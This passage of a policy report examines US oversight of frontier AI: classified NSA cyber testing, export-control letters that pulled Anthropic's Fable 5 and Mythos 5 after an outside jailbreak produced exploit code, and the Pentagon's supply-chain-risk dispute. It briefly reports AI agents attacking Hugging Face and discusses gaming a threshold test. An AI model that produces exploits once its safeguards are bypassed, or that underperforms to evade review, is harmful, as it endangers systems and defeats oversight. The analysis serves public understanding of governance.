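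Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, reached a similar conclusion to Conner's from the other side of politics. He told Semafor that the administration was building a "de facto licensing regime" that would be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's policy. The charge of arbitrariness is the stronger one, because an informal approval lacks the published conditions, decision deadline and right of appeal that normally come with a formal licence. If companies need the government's approval in practice, they might be better off with a licensing law.

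### The case for secrecy

Attackers could also use a good test of hacking ability to choose their targets. ExploitBench, the public benchmark that CAISI used, relies on browser flaws that already have patches. A secret test could include unpatched flaws, or working copies of the software that controls a power station, and so be closer to what a real enemy would try. Foreign spies could use the scores alone to work out which American model is most worth stealing.

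A secret threshold also makes cheating harder. If developers knew that a model counted as covered at 60 per cent, a company could avoid the review by submitting a version that scored 58. But secrecy keeps honest companies from knowing whether their models will be covered.

The NSA has expertise that few other testers can match. Its staff break into foreign networks and defend the government's own, so they know how a real intrusion differs from a simulation with no defenders in it. They can also compare what a model does with intelligence on what foreign hackers are already doing. A university laboratory could only partly judge how a simulation differs from a real intrusion, and could hardly make the comparison with intelligence at all.

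However, the same work gives the agency a conflict of interest. Breaking into foreign networks is easier when flaws stay unpatched, but the NSA also advises the clearinghouse meant to get flaws fixed. Section 3 doesn't specify what testers must do with a new flaw that a model finds during the 30 days.

None of these reasons explains why the framework itself is secret. An attacker would gain little from learning which office a company should call, what confidentiality terms apply or how a bank can become a trusted partner. Trump's order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. A White House official conceded to Axios that the framework isn't classified, but said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The White House didn't answer when Semafor asked for its reasons. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that the country "can't have secret,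 voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

The secrecy may also reduce participation. According to Semafor, companies that officials didn't brief may not volunteer for a review whose terms they can't read. Nolan reports that smaller developers and those that release open weights also worry that customers will prefer models that look "government-approved".

### Checking the NSA's work

Under the order, the NSA helps write the test and set the threshold, and its Director then decides which models have crossed it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that this leaves no outsider with the expertise to catch errors.

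Honest testers can easily make such errors. Suppose a benchmark has 40 tasks and a model is covered if it solves at least 20. A model that would solve 45 per cent of such tasks in the long run should fall short, but its score on a single run will vary by chance. If the tasks are independent, it will reach 20 a little under a third of the time. Testers can reduce this variation by running the benchmark repeatedly, but they then have to decide whether to count the model's best run or its average. The score also depends on other choices, such as how long the model may work on each task and which tools it has. Outside scientists often argue about these choices when a test is public, but in classified testing they don't know what the choices were.

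The federation proposes that the Pentagon appoint outside assessors that can handle classified information. These would be federally funded research and development centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which work mainly for the government under long-term contracts. They already have secure facilities and have worked with the agencies involved. Because their contracts restrict outside work, they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Cleared federal officials would still make the final decision. The federation compares this arrangement to FedRAMP, the program through which the government authorizes cloud services for its own use.

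This would probably catch many technical mistakes. It would do less to reduce the concentration of authority, since the research centers depend on the Pentagon for contracts and the Pentagon oversees the NSA. The federation accepts that another assessor would take time and money but considers both manageable. The time could be a problem if the assessor had to finish within the 30 days, but checking the benchmark and the threshold in advance would not delay any particular model.

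The public would still not see the results. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that the government will withhold the criteria and reasoning behind its evaluations. As a compromise, the government could publish whether a model was covered and whether its developer had fixed the problems testers found, while keeping the tasks and exploits secret. The order would allow this but doesn't require it.

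### Choosing the trusted partners

A trusted partner can use a model to defend itself before attackers have access to it, and perhaps before its business competitors do. The order has no criteria for choosing partners. Elsewhere it tells CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate, but it does not give any of them a right to be a partner. It is also not known whether foreign governments can qualify. For *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), Axios asked the European Union and Britain about the plans, and neither commented.

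Critics mainly fear favouritism. Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at Cato, warned that the government's role in the choice could lead to "weaponization against companies" in conflict with the administration (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*). Conner imagines officials secretly giving one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and refusing it to the other. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened, but without a published list or criteria, outsiders would find it hard to notice if it did.

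Letting companies choose who gets access isn't obviously fairer than letting the government choose. On the day Trump signed the order, Anthropic was expanding access to Mythos from about 50 organisations to about 200. A hospital that was left out had no more right to an explanation from Anthropic than it would have from the NSA. Companies also have a commercial reason to favour their best customers. Officials could correct for that by adding organisations that AI companies would overlook, such as small water utilities.

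The Federation of American Scientists proposes that NIST consult the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria based on an organisation's function. An electricity operator that was refused could then cite its function and ask why. The criteria could be public even if the organisations' names were secret, since enemies already know that power grids matter.

### What the scheme may miss

The Congressional Research Service says dangerous models could escape the scheme if major developers decline to take part, the criteria for covered models are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. It adds that federal systems would become a target if they collected sensitive details about models and cyber threats. Probing questions about training data and model design may also discourage companies from taking part. The order is unclear about who will do technical work such as building the benchmark,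 and with what resources.

The scheme is narrow partly by design. A model that could teach someone to make a biological virus but was mediocre at hacking would fall below the order's threshold. The framework reportedly includes a phrase about national-security risks that might cover such a model, but this is unclear without a definition. Extending the scheme to biology would take more than adding questions, because a laboratory trial would not fit into 30 days.

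The White House Accord of September covers some of the risks missing from the NSA's benchmark, but it relies on the companies' own controls. Officials and the companies met on 3 December to set dates for the promised checks. The internal teams and outside auditors are due by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), and the companies aim to complete the board reviews by 31 January 2027. The companies will pay the auditors, who will cover a wider set of dangers than the benchmark.

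### Bills for compulsory testing

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act goes furthest towards making testing compulsory. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. It would set up an Energy Department program to test models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers would have to take part before deploying such a model, with a penalty of at least $1 million a day for violations. The tests would be much broader than the NSA's, covering loss of control and adversaries' use of models as weapons.

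A developer can calculate its computing use before training starts, so it would know in advance whether the law applied. But computing power is only a rough guide to danger, and a smaller model trained mainly on code might be better at hacking than a larger one. The bill would also allow classified tests, so compulsory tests could still be secret. It would require developers to take part and supply information, but not to pass the tests.

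The Congressional Research Service also lists the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 (H.R. 6356) among the proposals that would mandate evaluation before deployment. That bill addresses discrimination, for example by software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan. It would apply to a simple tenant-screening program of no interest to intelligence agencies, but would do little about a model that writes exploits. Both bills would make testing compulsory, but they cover almost entirely different risks.

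The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 was still a discussion draft in July, a text that lawmakers circulate for comment before introducing a bill. The Congressional Research Service says it outlines frameworks for transparency, assessment, and security testing of frontier models. It is unclear whether this testing would be compulsory, since the service uses the word "mandate" only for the civil-rights bill.

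Representative Lori Trahan's bipartisan FRONTIER Act would put civilians in charge of overseeing frontier models. She argues that oversight should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus". Conner sees this bill and the AI Kill Switch Act, both introduced in 2026, as early attempts at what he wants, which includes a temporary presidential power to restrict a dangerous model. He would require the government to disclose each use of that power and let the developer challenge it in court. Court review may be necessary anyway. If judges decide that releasing a model is speech, the First Amendment would probably require a licensing law to have clear standards and quick decisions.

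None of these proposals had become law by the autumn. Altman said in September that Congress had still not set up the basic framework he expected when he testified in 2023, and blamed this partly on how fast the technology changes. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

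## Emergency and export-control powers over AI models

Congress has not passed a law that lets the government inspect or stop a new AI model, but two presidents have drawn some of that power from older statutes. Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 so that the government could direct American industry during the Korean War. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 governs trade in goods and technology that a foreign military could use. Both laws give the executive wide discretion because decisions about wars and arms sales can't wait for hearings. But however harmful a problem is, officials can use these laws only if they can connect it to defence. That plausibly covers a model that helps foreigners break into power stations, but not one that rejects job applicants because of their race.

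### The reporting rule of 2023

In Executive Order 14110, Biden used the Defense Production Act to make companies tell the Commerce Department about their most powerful models. A company training, or intending to train, a potential dual-use model had to describe its plans and how it protected the training process from spies and saboteurs. It also had to say who held the model's weights and how it guarded them, and share the results of its red-team tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report where the clusters were and how much computing power they had.

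Until Commerce wrote a better definition, the rule covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, where an operation is a single calculation, such as a multiplication. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, roughly the speed of the best chips of the time, 10,000 chips would take about 290 days to reach the threshold, and 100,000 chips would take 29 days. As far as outsiders could estimate, no model on the market in October 2023 had been trained with that much computing, so the rule would mostly affect the next generation. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, Biden set the threshold a thousand times lower.

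The rule required only disclosure, so a company whose model had done alarmingly well at designing pathogens had to report the result but could still release the model. Commerce tested its questions in a pilot survey in 2024 and that September proposed a permanent regulation requiring quarterly reports.

The Defense Production Act lets the government demand information for studies of whether American industry can meet the country's defence needs. Critics, mostly Republicans and business groups, thought Biden had stretched this power too far. A conventional study might measure how many castings a foundry can pour in a month. Asking whether a chatbot helps amateurs make a pathogen is an inquiry into a product's dangers, which they believed Congress had not authorized. Commerce answered, roughly, that the armed forces and their suppliers would depend on these models, so it had to know whether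 they were reliable and safe from theft. That seems a good justification for the questions about stolen weights but a weaker one for requesting red-team results.

No court settled the matter. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and Commerce never issued the final regulation. The reporting requirement began and ended without a vote in Congress.

### The letter of 12 June 2026

Republicans objected to Biden's reporting requirement, and Trump ended it. Seventeen months later, his administration used export law to take two models off the market.

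On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking and went on general release. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for finding and fixing software flaws. Officials called the company at 1 pm that Friday and gave it 90 minutes to withdraw both models, according to an Axios report summarised in *Trump administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to remove AI models* (Demir, 2026). A letter from the Commerce Department arrived at 5:21 pm.

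Commerce Secretary Lutnick wrote that Anthropic now needed a licence before it let any "foreign person", anywhere in the world, use either of its newest AI models. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to a Bloomberg report in Business Standard. Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, called the restriction the first export control to target specific AI models.

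Commerce usually controls a technology by adding it to a published list, which companies can check to see whether they need a licence. Lutnick instead used an "is informed" letter, which lets the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) privately tell a single company that it now needs a licence. Officials had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Outsiders had to guess at the legal basis until Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* recounts.

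Lutnick cited two provisions. The first, section 744.22 of the export regulations, concerns technology for military intelligence services in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. But his licence requirement applied to a Canadian student as well as a Chinese officer, and he named no military use. The second, in the Export Control Reform Act, allows "interim controls" on emerging technology that is essential to national security, which seems to fit the case better.

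### Why everyone lost access

Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. If an American chip company shows a controlled design to an Indian engineer at its office in Texas, the law treats that as an export to India. The rule doesn't apply to US citizens or lawful permanent residents (green-card holders).

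Anthropic therefore had to cut off some of its own staff. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, pointed out that such a control could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix whatever worried the government. He thought it would also make it hard for American companies to recruit foreign talent in the long run.

Customers were a bigger problem because Anthropic had no reliable way to check their nationality in real time. An email address or a credit card doesn't reveal it, and many requests come from software, with no person logging in. A law firm's guide in the National Law Review warned that a company's internal tools might automatically send prompts to a controlled model, which could be a deemed export if a foreign contractor was using the tool. The order took effect immediately. Under export law, even innocent mistakes are punishable by fines, and wilful violations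 by up to 20 years in prison. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, and left its older models running.

### Whether using a model is an export

Export law probably does not reach this far. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things Commerce might have been trying to control: the model's weights, its answers, and access to the running model.

The weights are the clearest case, because anyone who has them has the technology itself. But customers never receive the weights. They send prompts to Anthropic's servers and get back answers, so a control on the weights alone would have affected only the company's foreign staff.

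A model's answer might count as controlled technology if it contains information needed to develop or use something already controlled, such as software for cyberattacks. That theory could cover a working exploit but not help with a tax return, and Lutnick did not distinguish between such answers in his letter.

The government's case for controlling access is weaker still. The deemed-export rule applies to a "release" of technology, and the Harvard essay argues that a release has to reveal the technology. BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access alone is not enough, and it has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. Commerce could reply that access lets a rival copy a model by distillation, which means sending the model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this.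 But ordinary software poses a similar risk. A skilled engineer can laboriously work back to a program's source code from its object code, the version that a computer runs, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover object code.

The House of Representatives also seems to have doubted that existing export law covers foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. In January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the law to such use and would be largely unnecessary if the law already covered it.

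The Commerce Department had no obvious alternative. In May 2025 the administration had rescinded the Biden rule that put model weights on the published control list. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis of most American sanctions, covers some cloud services, but Congress exempted "informational materials" from it, and a model's answers arguably qualify.

### What the two sides said

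Anthropic and the administration agreed that an outside tester had got past some of Fable's safeguards, but they agreed on little else. Anthropic's account comes mainly from its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The administration's account comes from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, and from unnamed officials quoted in *How Anthropic lost the White House's trust*, a Washington Post report reprinted in The Spokesman-Review.

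| Disputed point | Anthropic and people close to it | Current and former officials |
|---|---|---|
| The jailbreak | Narrow, exposing minor flaws that other public models could also find | Grave, enabling someone to operate a cyber weapon |
| The company's response | It asked what the threat was so that it could fix it | It refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model |
| Warning | Officials first threatened export controls on 12 June | Officials had been considering them for weeks |
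| Access to Mythos | It shared the disputed recipient's name and quickly revoked that firm's access | It took days to identify about 50 new recipients |

The public evidence favours Anthropic on how serious the jailbreak was, though much of it comes from the company. Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies its computing power, did the testing. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon's researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same exploit task to eight other models, including one of its small, cheap ones and China's Kimi K2.7, and all eight succeeded. If that is right, a foreign hacker could have got the same help from a Chinese model. TechSpot's *Anthropic's Mythos AI reportedly cracked NSA classified systems in hours* reported that Alex Stamos, a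 former head of security at Facebook, reviewed the research and agreed with Anthropic's assessment. However, Anthropic's first statement mentioned only finding and fixing flaws, not the exploit.

Officials had reason to fear a worse jailbreak. On 11 June Senator Mark Warner said the head of the NSA had told him that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* adds context that was missing online, explaining that this was an authorised test and that Warner mentioned it to argue for faster testing of models before release. His remark helps explain why officials wanted Fable's safeguards to hold, since Mythos was the model behind them, but it is not evidence that Amazon's technique came close to unlocking those abilities.

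In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Lawrence (2026) quotes a senior official who blamed Anthropic's reaction to the government's concerns. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, made a similar claim in October. According to Stan (2026), in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*, he told *The Information* that Anthropic had refused to pull back a jailbroken model and was under export controls within two hours. A company given 90 minutes to withdraw its main product, with no details of the threat, might well ask questions first. Whether that amounts to a refusal depends on what each side said, and no record of the calls is public.

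An earlier reported dispute may explain more. Officials told the Washington Post that they had approved a list from Anthropic of 111 organisations due to receive Mythos, and later learned that about 50 more already had access. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of having ties to China. The Pentagon, the CIA and the NSA then pushed for export controls, but others in the administration held them back. The person close to Anthropic denied that it had withheld the telecommunications company's name. Even so, if officials had already stopped trusting Anthropic, that would help explain why a fairly modest jailbreak provoked such a strong response. A dispute over access to Mythos would justify requiring a licence for Mythos, but it doesn't explain why the response covered Fable too.

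Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision was based on "our evaluation of the risks," not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive. S&P Global (2026) reported that when members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested Fable's safeguards from before and after the dispute and agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. CAISI has published nothing about this, so the only public account of its findings is Anthropic's.

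### How access came back

The administration lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). On 30 June Lutnick wrote in a letter that a licence was "no longer required" for either Mythos 5 or Fable 5 (Cyber Security News, 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Fable 5 was available again worldwide the next day.

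In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a small AI system that detects dangerous requests. The company says it blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time but raises more false alarms during ordinary programming. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks quickly, set aside computing power for government tests, and work on a voluntary industry standard. With Amazon, Microsoft and Google, it is drafting a scale for jailbreaks, which the two sides lacked in June. The scale would score how much new ability a technique gives an attacker, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find.

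Bove (2026) calls the truce fragile in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Noqta's *US Lifts Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the government could restore the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. It is hard to tell how much the new classifier influenced the decision to lift them. Trump had also met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at a summit in France, and on 21 June he told Axios that he no longer considered Amodei a threat to national security.

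### In court

People who object to a federal agency's decision usually sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a judge strike down a decision that is arbitrary or poorly explained. The Export Control Reform Act exempts export controls from most of that law, including its public notice requirement and its provisions on court review. A plaintiff can still argue that officials exceeded the powers Congress gave them or violated the Constitution. These claims are harder to win because the judge considers whether the government was allowed to act at all and mostly ignores its reasons.

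Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that had built its product on Fable 5, sued on 23 June and asked a federal judge in Washington to vacate the order, according to The Next Web (2026). Legion argued that Commerce had gone beyond the Export Control Reform Act and other laws (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026)). It dropped the suit once access returned. One of its lawyers, quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), said every company building on American AI still faces the same threat.

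Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) doubted that the order would survive a challenge by Anthropic, partly because officials had used the authority ad hoc. That may be right, but a developer losing sales has a strong reason to negotiate rather than sue, and once the government lifts the controls, a court has little left to decide. The government could therefore use the power repeatedly without having to defend it in court.

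Michael defended the practice by citing earlier limits on exporting encryption, but that history supports him less than it seems to. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that requiring a licence to publish encryption source code abroad was an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The full court withdrew the panel's decision so it could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before there was a new ruling.

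### A fast power with few limits

The best argument for the June order is its speed. Writing a regulation would have taken months, and if a jailbreak really had given Fable's users the full abilities of Mythos, anyone with an account could have used them in that time. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* calls the government's case persuasive because officials can stop the export first and settle the technical merits later. They also don't have to prove the danger in public, which could mean publishing the jailbreak. The weakness of this approach is that officials never had to settle the merits in front of anyone outside the negotiations.

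The order was also blunt, mainly because nationality is a poor guide to who will misuse a model. As written, it would have let an American criminal keep using Fable while cutting off a British hospital's security team. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, called the move "baffling" (Hendrix, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook*). Close allies had been using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems, and the same administration had been loosening controls on advanced chip sales to China. By Anthropic's count, an earlier version of Mythos had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities between April and late May, so every week without the model delayed some of that work.

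Because Lutnick gave no reasons, other companies couldn't learn from the case. Anthropic claimed that if officials recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, nobody could release a new one. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber abilities, so it was presumably applying some other standard that it didn't disclose. Rozenshtein raises the possibility that the order was part of a campaign against Anthropic, which the Pentagon had already labelled a supply-chain risk. Defense Secretary Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. This doesn't prove a grudge, since Amazon's report concerned only Fable, but a private letter to one company makes a grudge difficult to rule out. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained that the government was increasingly making major policy through such letters. Kessler confirmed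 that they don't need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

The letter came ten days after Trump disclaimed mandatory licensing in Executive Order 14409. That promise didn't cover export law, but the difference matters little to a company deciding whether to cooperate. Kessler warned that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to restrict the spread of a model whose developer ignored the voluntary path. He also expected the government to write more rules on frontier releases, although he told a Republican member that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

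However, cooperation did not protect Anthropic. The company says the government spent weeks helping to test Fable's safeguards before the launch, and Demir quotes a source who says officials had approved the release. The formal testing scheme did not exist yet, and people can find new jailbreaks after any test. Still, the government has never promised not to act against a model it has tested, so it is unclear what a developer gains by submitting one early.

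Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block an unsafe model. Two days before the letter arrived, Amodei published an essay calling for mandatory testing by qualified third parties, a power to stop deployments that pose unacceptable risks, and protection against political favouritism. Rozenshtein likewise wants Congress to set standards and a procedure.

The AI Kill Switch Act would let CISA order frontier developers to install the means to throttle, suspend or shut down their systems. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in July after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face (DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026)). An opinion article in CyberScoop argues that the problem is not that simple. Shutting down a model that runs only on its developer's servers may be relatively easy, since Anthropic did it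 within hours. A new law would be more useful if it specified what evidence justifies a shutdown, how long one can last and who hears the appeal.

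## When a company's usage limits are treated as a security risk

Military officials want a model that its maker can't turn off. Suppose analysts at a military headquarters use a model to sort intercepted messages, and its developer forbids some of that work. A safety researcher would call the rule a safeguard, but a commander may see an outside company with the power to halt an operation, which a saboteur also wants. In early 2026 the Pentagon took the commander's view of Anthropic and declared the company a supply-chain risk, a finding that a supplier endangers national-security systems, which can bar the supplier from contracts.

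### The disputed uses

Intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon had a version called Claude Gov, with looser usage rules than the public version. These allowed users, for example, to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. But the rules always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which is roughly the use of weapons that kill without a person making the decision. Neither side disputed these facts, which appear in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin's ruling on one of Anthropic's two lawsuits.

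The Pentagon did not at first treat Anthropic's usage limits as a security risk. While they were in force, it gave the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. The dispute began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a new military platform. The Pentagon wanted a clause allowing it and its contractors to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance and autonomous killing. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

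Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, objected to autonomous warfare on technical grounds. He thought Claude could not yet carry it out reliably, a concern that would weaken with a better model. He objected to mass surveillance mainly on legal grounds, arguing that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address", so a promise to stay within the law would not prevent them. More capable AI would strengthen this objection.

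Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because one treats the company as a danger to the armed forces and the other treats it as essential to them. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

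### The designation

At 3:47 pm on 27 February, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on X and added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, that would bar a company that sells boots to the army from using Claude for its payroll.

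The formal notices reached Anthropic on 4 March and relied on two laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. Congress passed one in 2010, out of concern that foreign-made components left military networks open to attack. It lets the defence secretary keep a supplier out of national security systems, the computer systems used for intelligence, weapons and command. Congress defined the risk as one that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" such a system. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions mention foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements". The other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, gives a similar power in somewhat different words.

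Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, set out the case against Anthropic in a four-page memo dated 2 March, three days after Hegseth had announced the result. Michael had also been negotiating the contract. He made four main claims:

- Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation.
- It had demanded an "approval role" in operational decisions.
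- It had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".
- Its leadership had questioned a permitted use of Claude while an operation was under way.

In the lawsuit, Anthropic refuted the technical claim by showing that a deployed Claude model is static and that the company cannot access military systems to alter it or shut it down. To change the model, the company has to supply a whole new one, which the Pentagon and cloud companies test before anyone uses it. The government offered no evidence against this and relied instead on the fear that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version.

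The approval role is more troubling if Michael's account is right. He declared that Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Few commanders would accept that during an attack. But the requirement would have applied only to exceptions to the two bans, and Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any wider say. The questioning was a comment by an unnamed executive to a software vendor, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use.

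Michael himself doesn't seem to have treated the company as an enemy. On the morning of 4 March, two days after he called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat" in his memo, he wrote to Amodei in an email about the latest contract draft, "I think we are very close here."

### Effects on other contractors

Many companies build Claude into products they sell to the government, or use it to write the software for those products, and they had to guess which of these uses Hegseth had banned. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, a law firm's briefing, reports that the Justice Department described a much narrower ban in court than Hegseth had in his post. It said contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. They could even use it under a general licence to write code for a national security system, as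 long as Anthropic wasn't a formal subcontractor. The government also conceded that no law supported the wider boycott, though Hegseth never withdrew it.

By the time government lawyers said this, customers were already leaving. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. Anthropic estimated that, if the measures stood, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from military contractors and related clients, and billions of dollars in 2026. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue kept growing in the spring, but by then a court had suspended most of the measures.

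### What other developers accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic at the February meeting that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. Within hours of the break, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. He was criticizing a competitor that had just taken his customer, and his judgement is hard to check because the order doesn't reproduce the contract. Given Hegseth's instruction of 9 January, any contract signed since presumably allows any lawful use in some form. The safety layer might therefore work as a technical precaution, but it could hardly give OpenAI a right to refuse a lawful use.

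OpenAI's deal also shows that one company's limits achieve little if a competitor is willing to work without them. If the Pentagon wants to use AI for mass surveillance, Anthropic's refusal does little more than keep Claude out of it. Even so, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in their personal capacities supporting Anthropic.

### The two lawsuits

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the 2018 law sends challenges straight to the federal appeals court in Washington. The results so far conflict:

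| | Designation under the 2010 law | Designation under the 2018 law |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit Court of Appeals, Washington |
| Early ruling | Suspended, 26 March | Left in force, 8 April |
| Main ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful, by 2 votes to 1, 25 September |
| In late November | Blocked | In force, with a request for rehearing pending |

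Judge Lin in San Francisco found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. To prove retaliation, a plaintiff must show that the Constitution protected its speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still escape liability by proving that it would have done the same without the speech. Anthropic had strong evidence of motive, since Hegseth acted the day after Amodei's public statement and complained of his "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael's memo cited the company's dealings with the press. The government replied that it had acted because of the contract dispute, but the usage limits had been in place for two years without anyone calling them a risk.

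Judge Lin also thought the 2010 law was about covert sabotage, not a supplier openly insisting on a contract term. The procedure was also faulty. Hegseth had to tell Congress which less drastic measures he had considered, but his six identical letters to committees discussed none. Pentagon rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead. Anthropic had no chance to answer the claims beforehand, which violated its right to due process. Lin cited an August ruling in which the D.C. Circuit held that the government owed advance notice even to Hesai, a firm it had listed as a "Chinese military company".

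She rejected one of Anthropic's arguments, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers by telling agencies to stop using its products. She also left the Pentagon free to drop Anthropic by lawful means and buy from someone else.

The Washington judges gave the government's security claims more weight from the start. In April, they declined to suspend the designation, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

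Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the September decision, which Rao joined. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes his central point, that Anthropic admits it "encodes restrictions into Claude" to prevent tasks it disapproves of, so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would design a model to refuse work the contract allowed. Katsas did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but thought them irrelevant, because the legal definition depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that he based this partly on reading "otherwise manipulate" in the 2018 law to mean "arrange, operate, or control". Manipulation in that sense need not be malicious.

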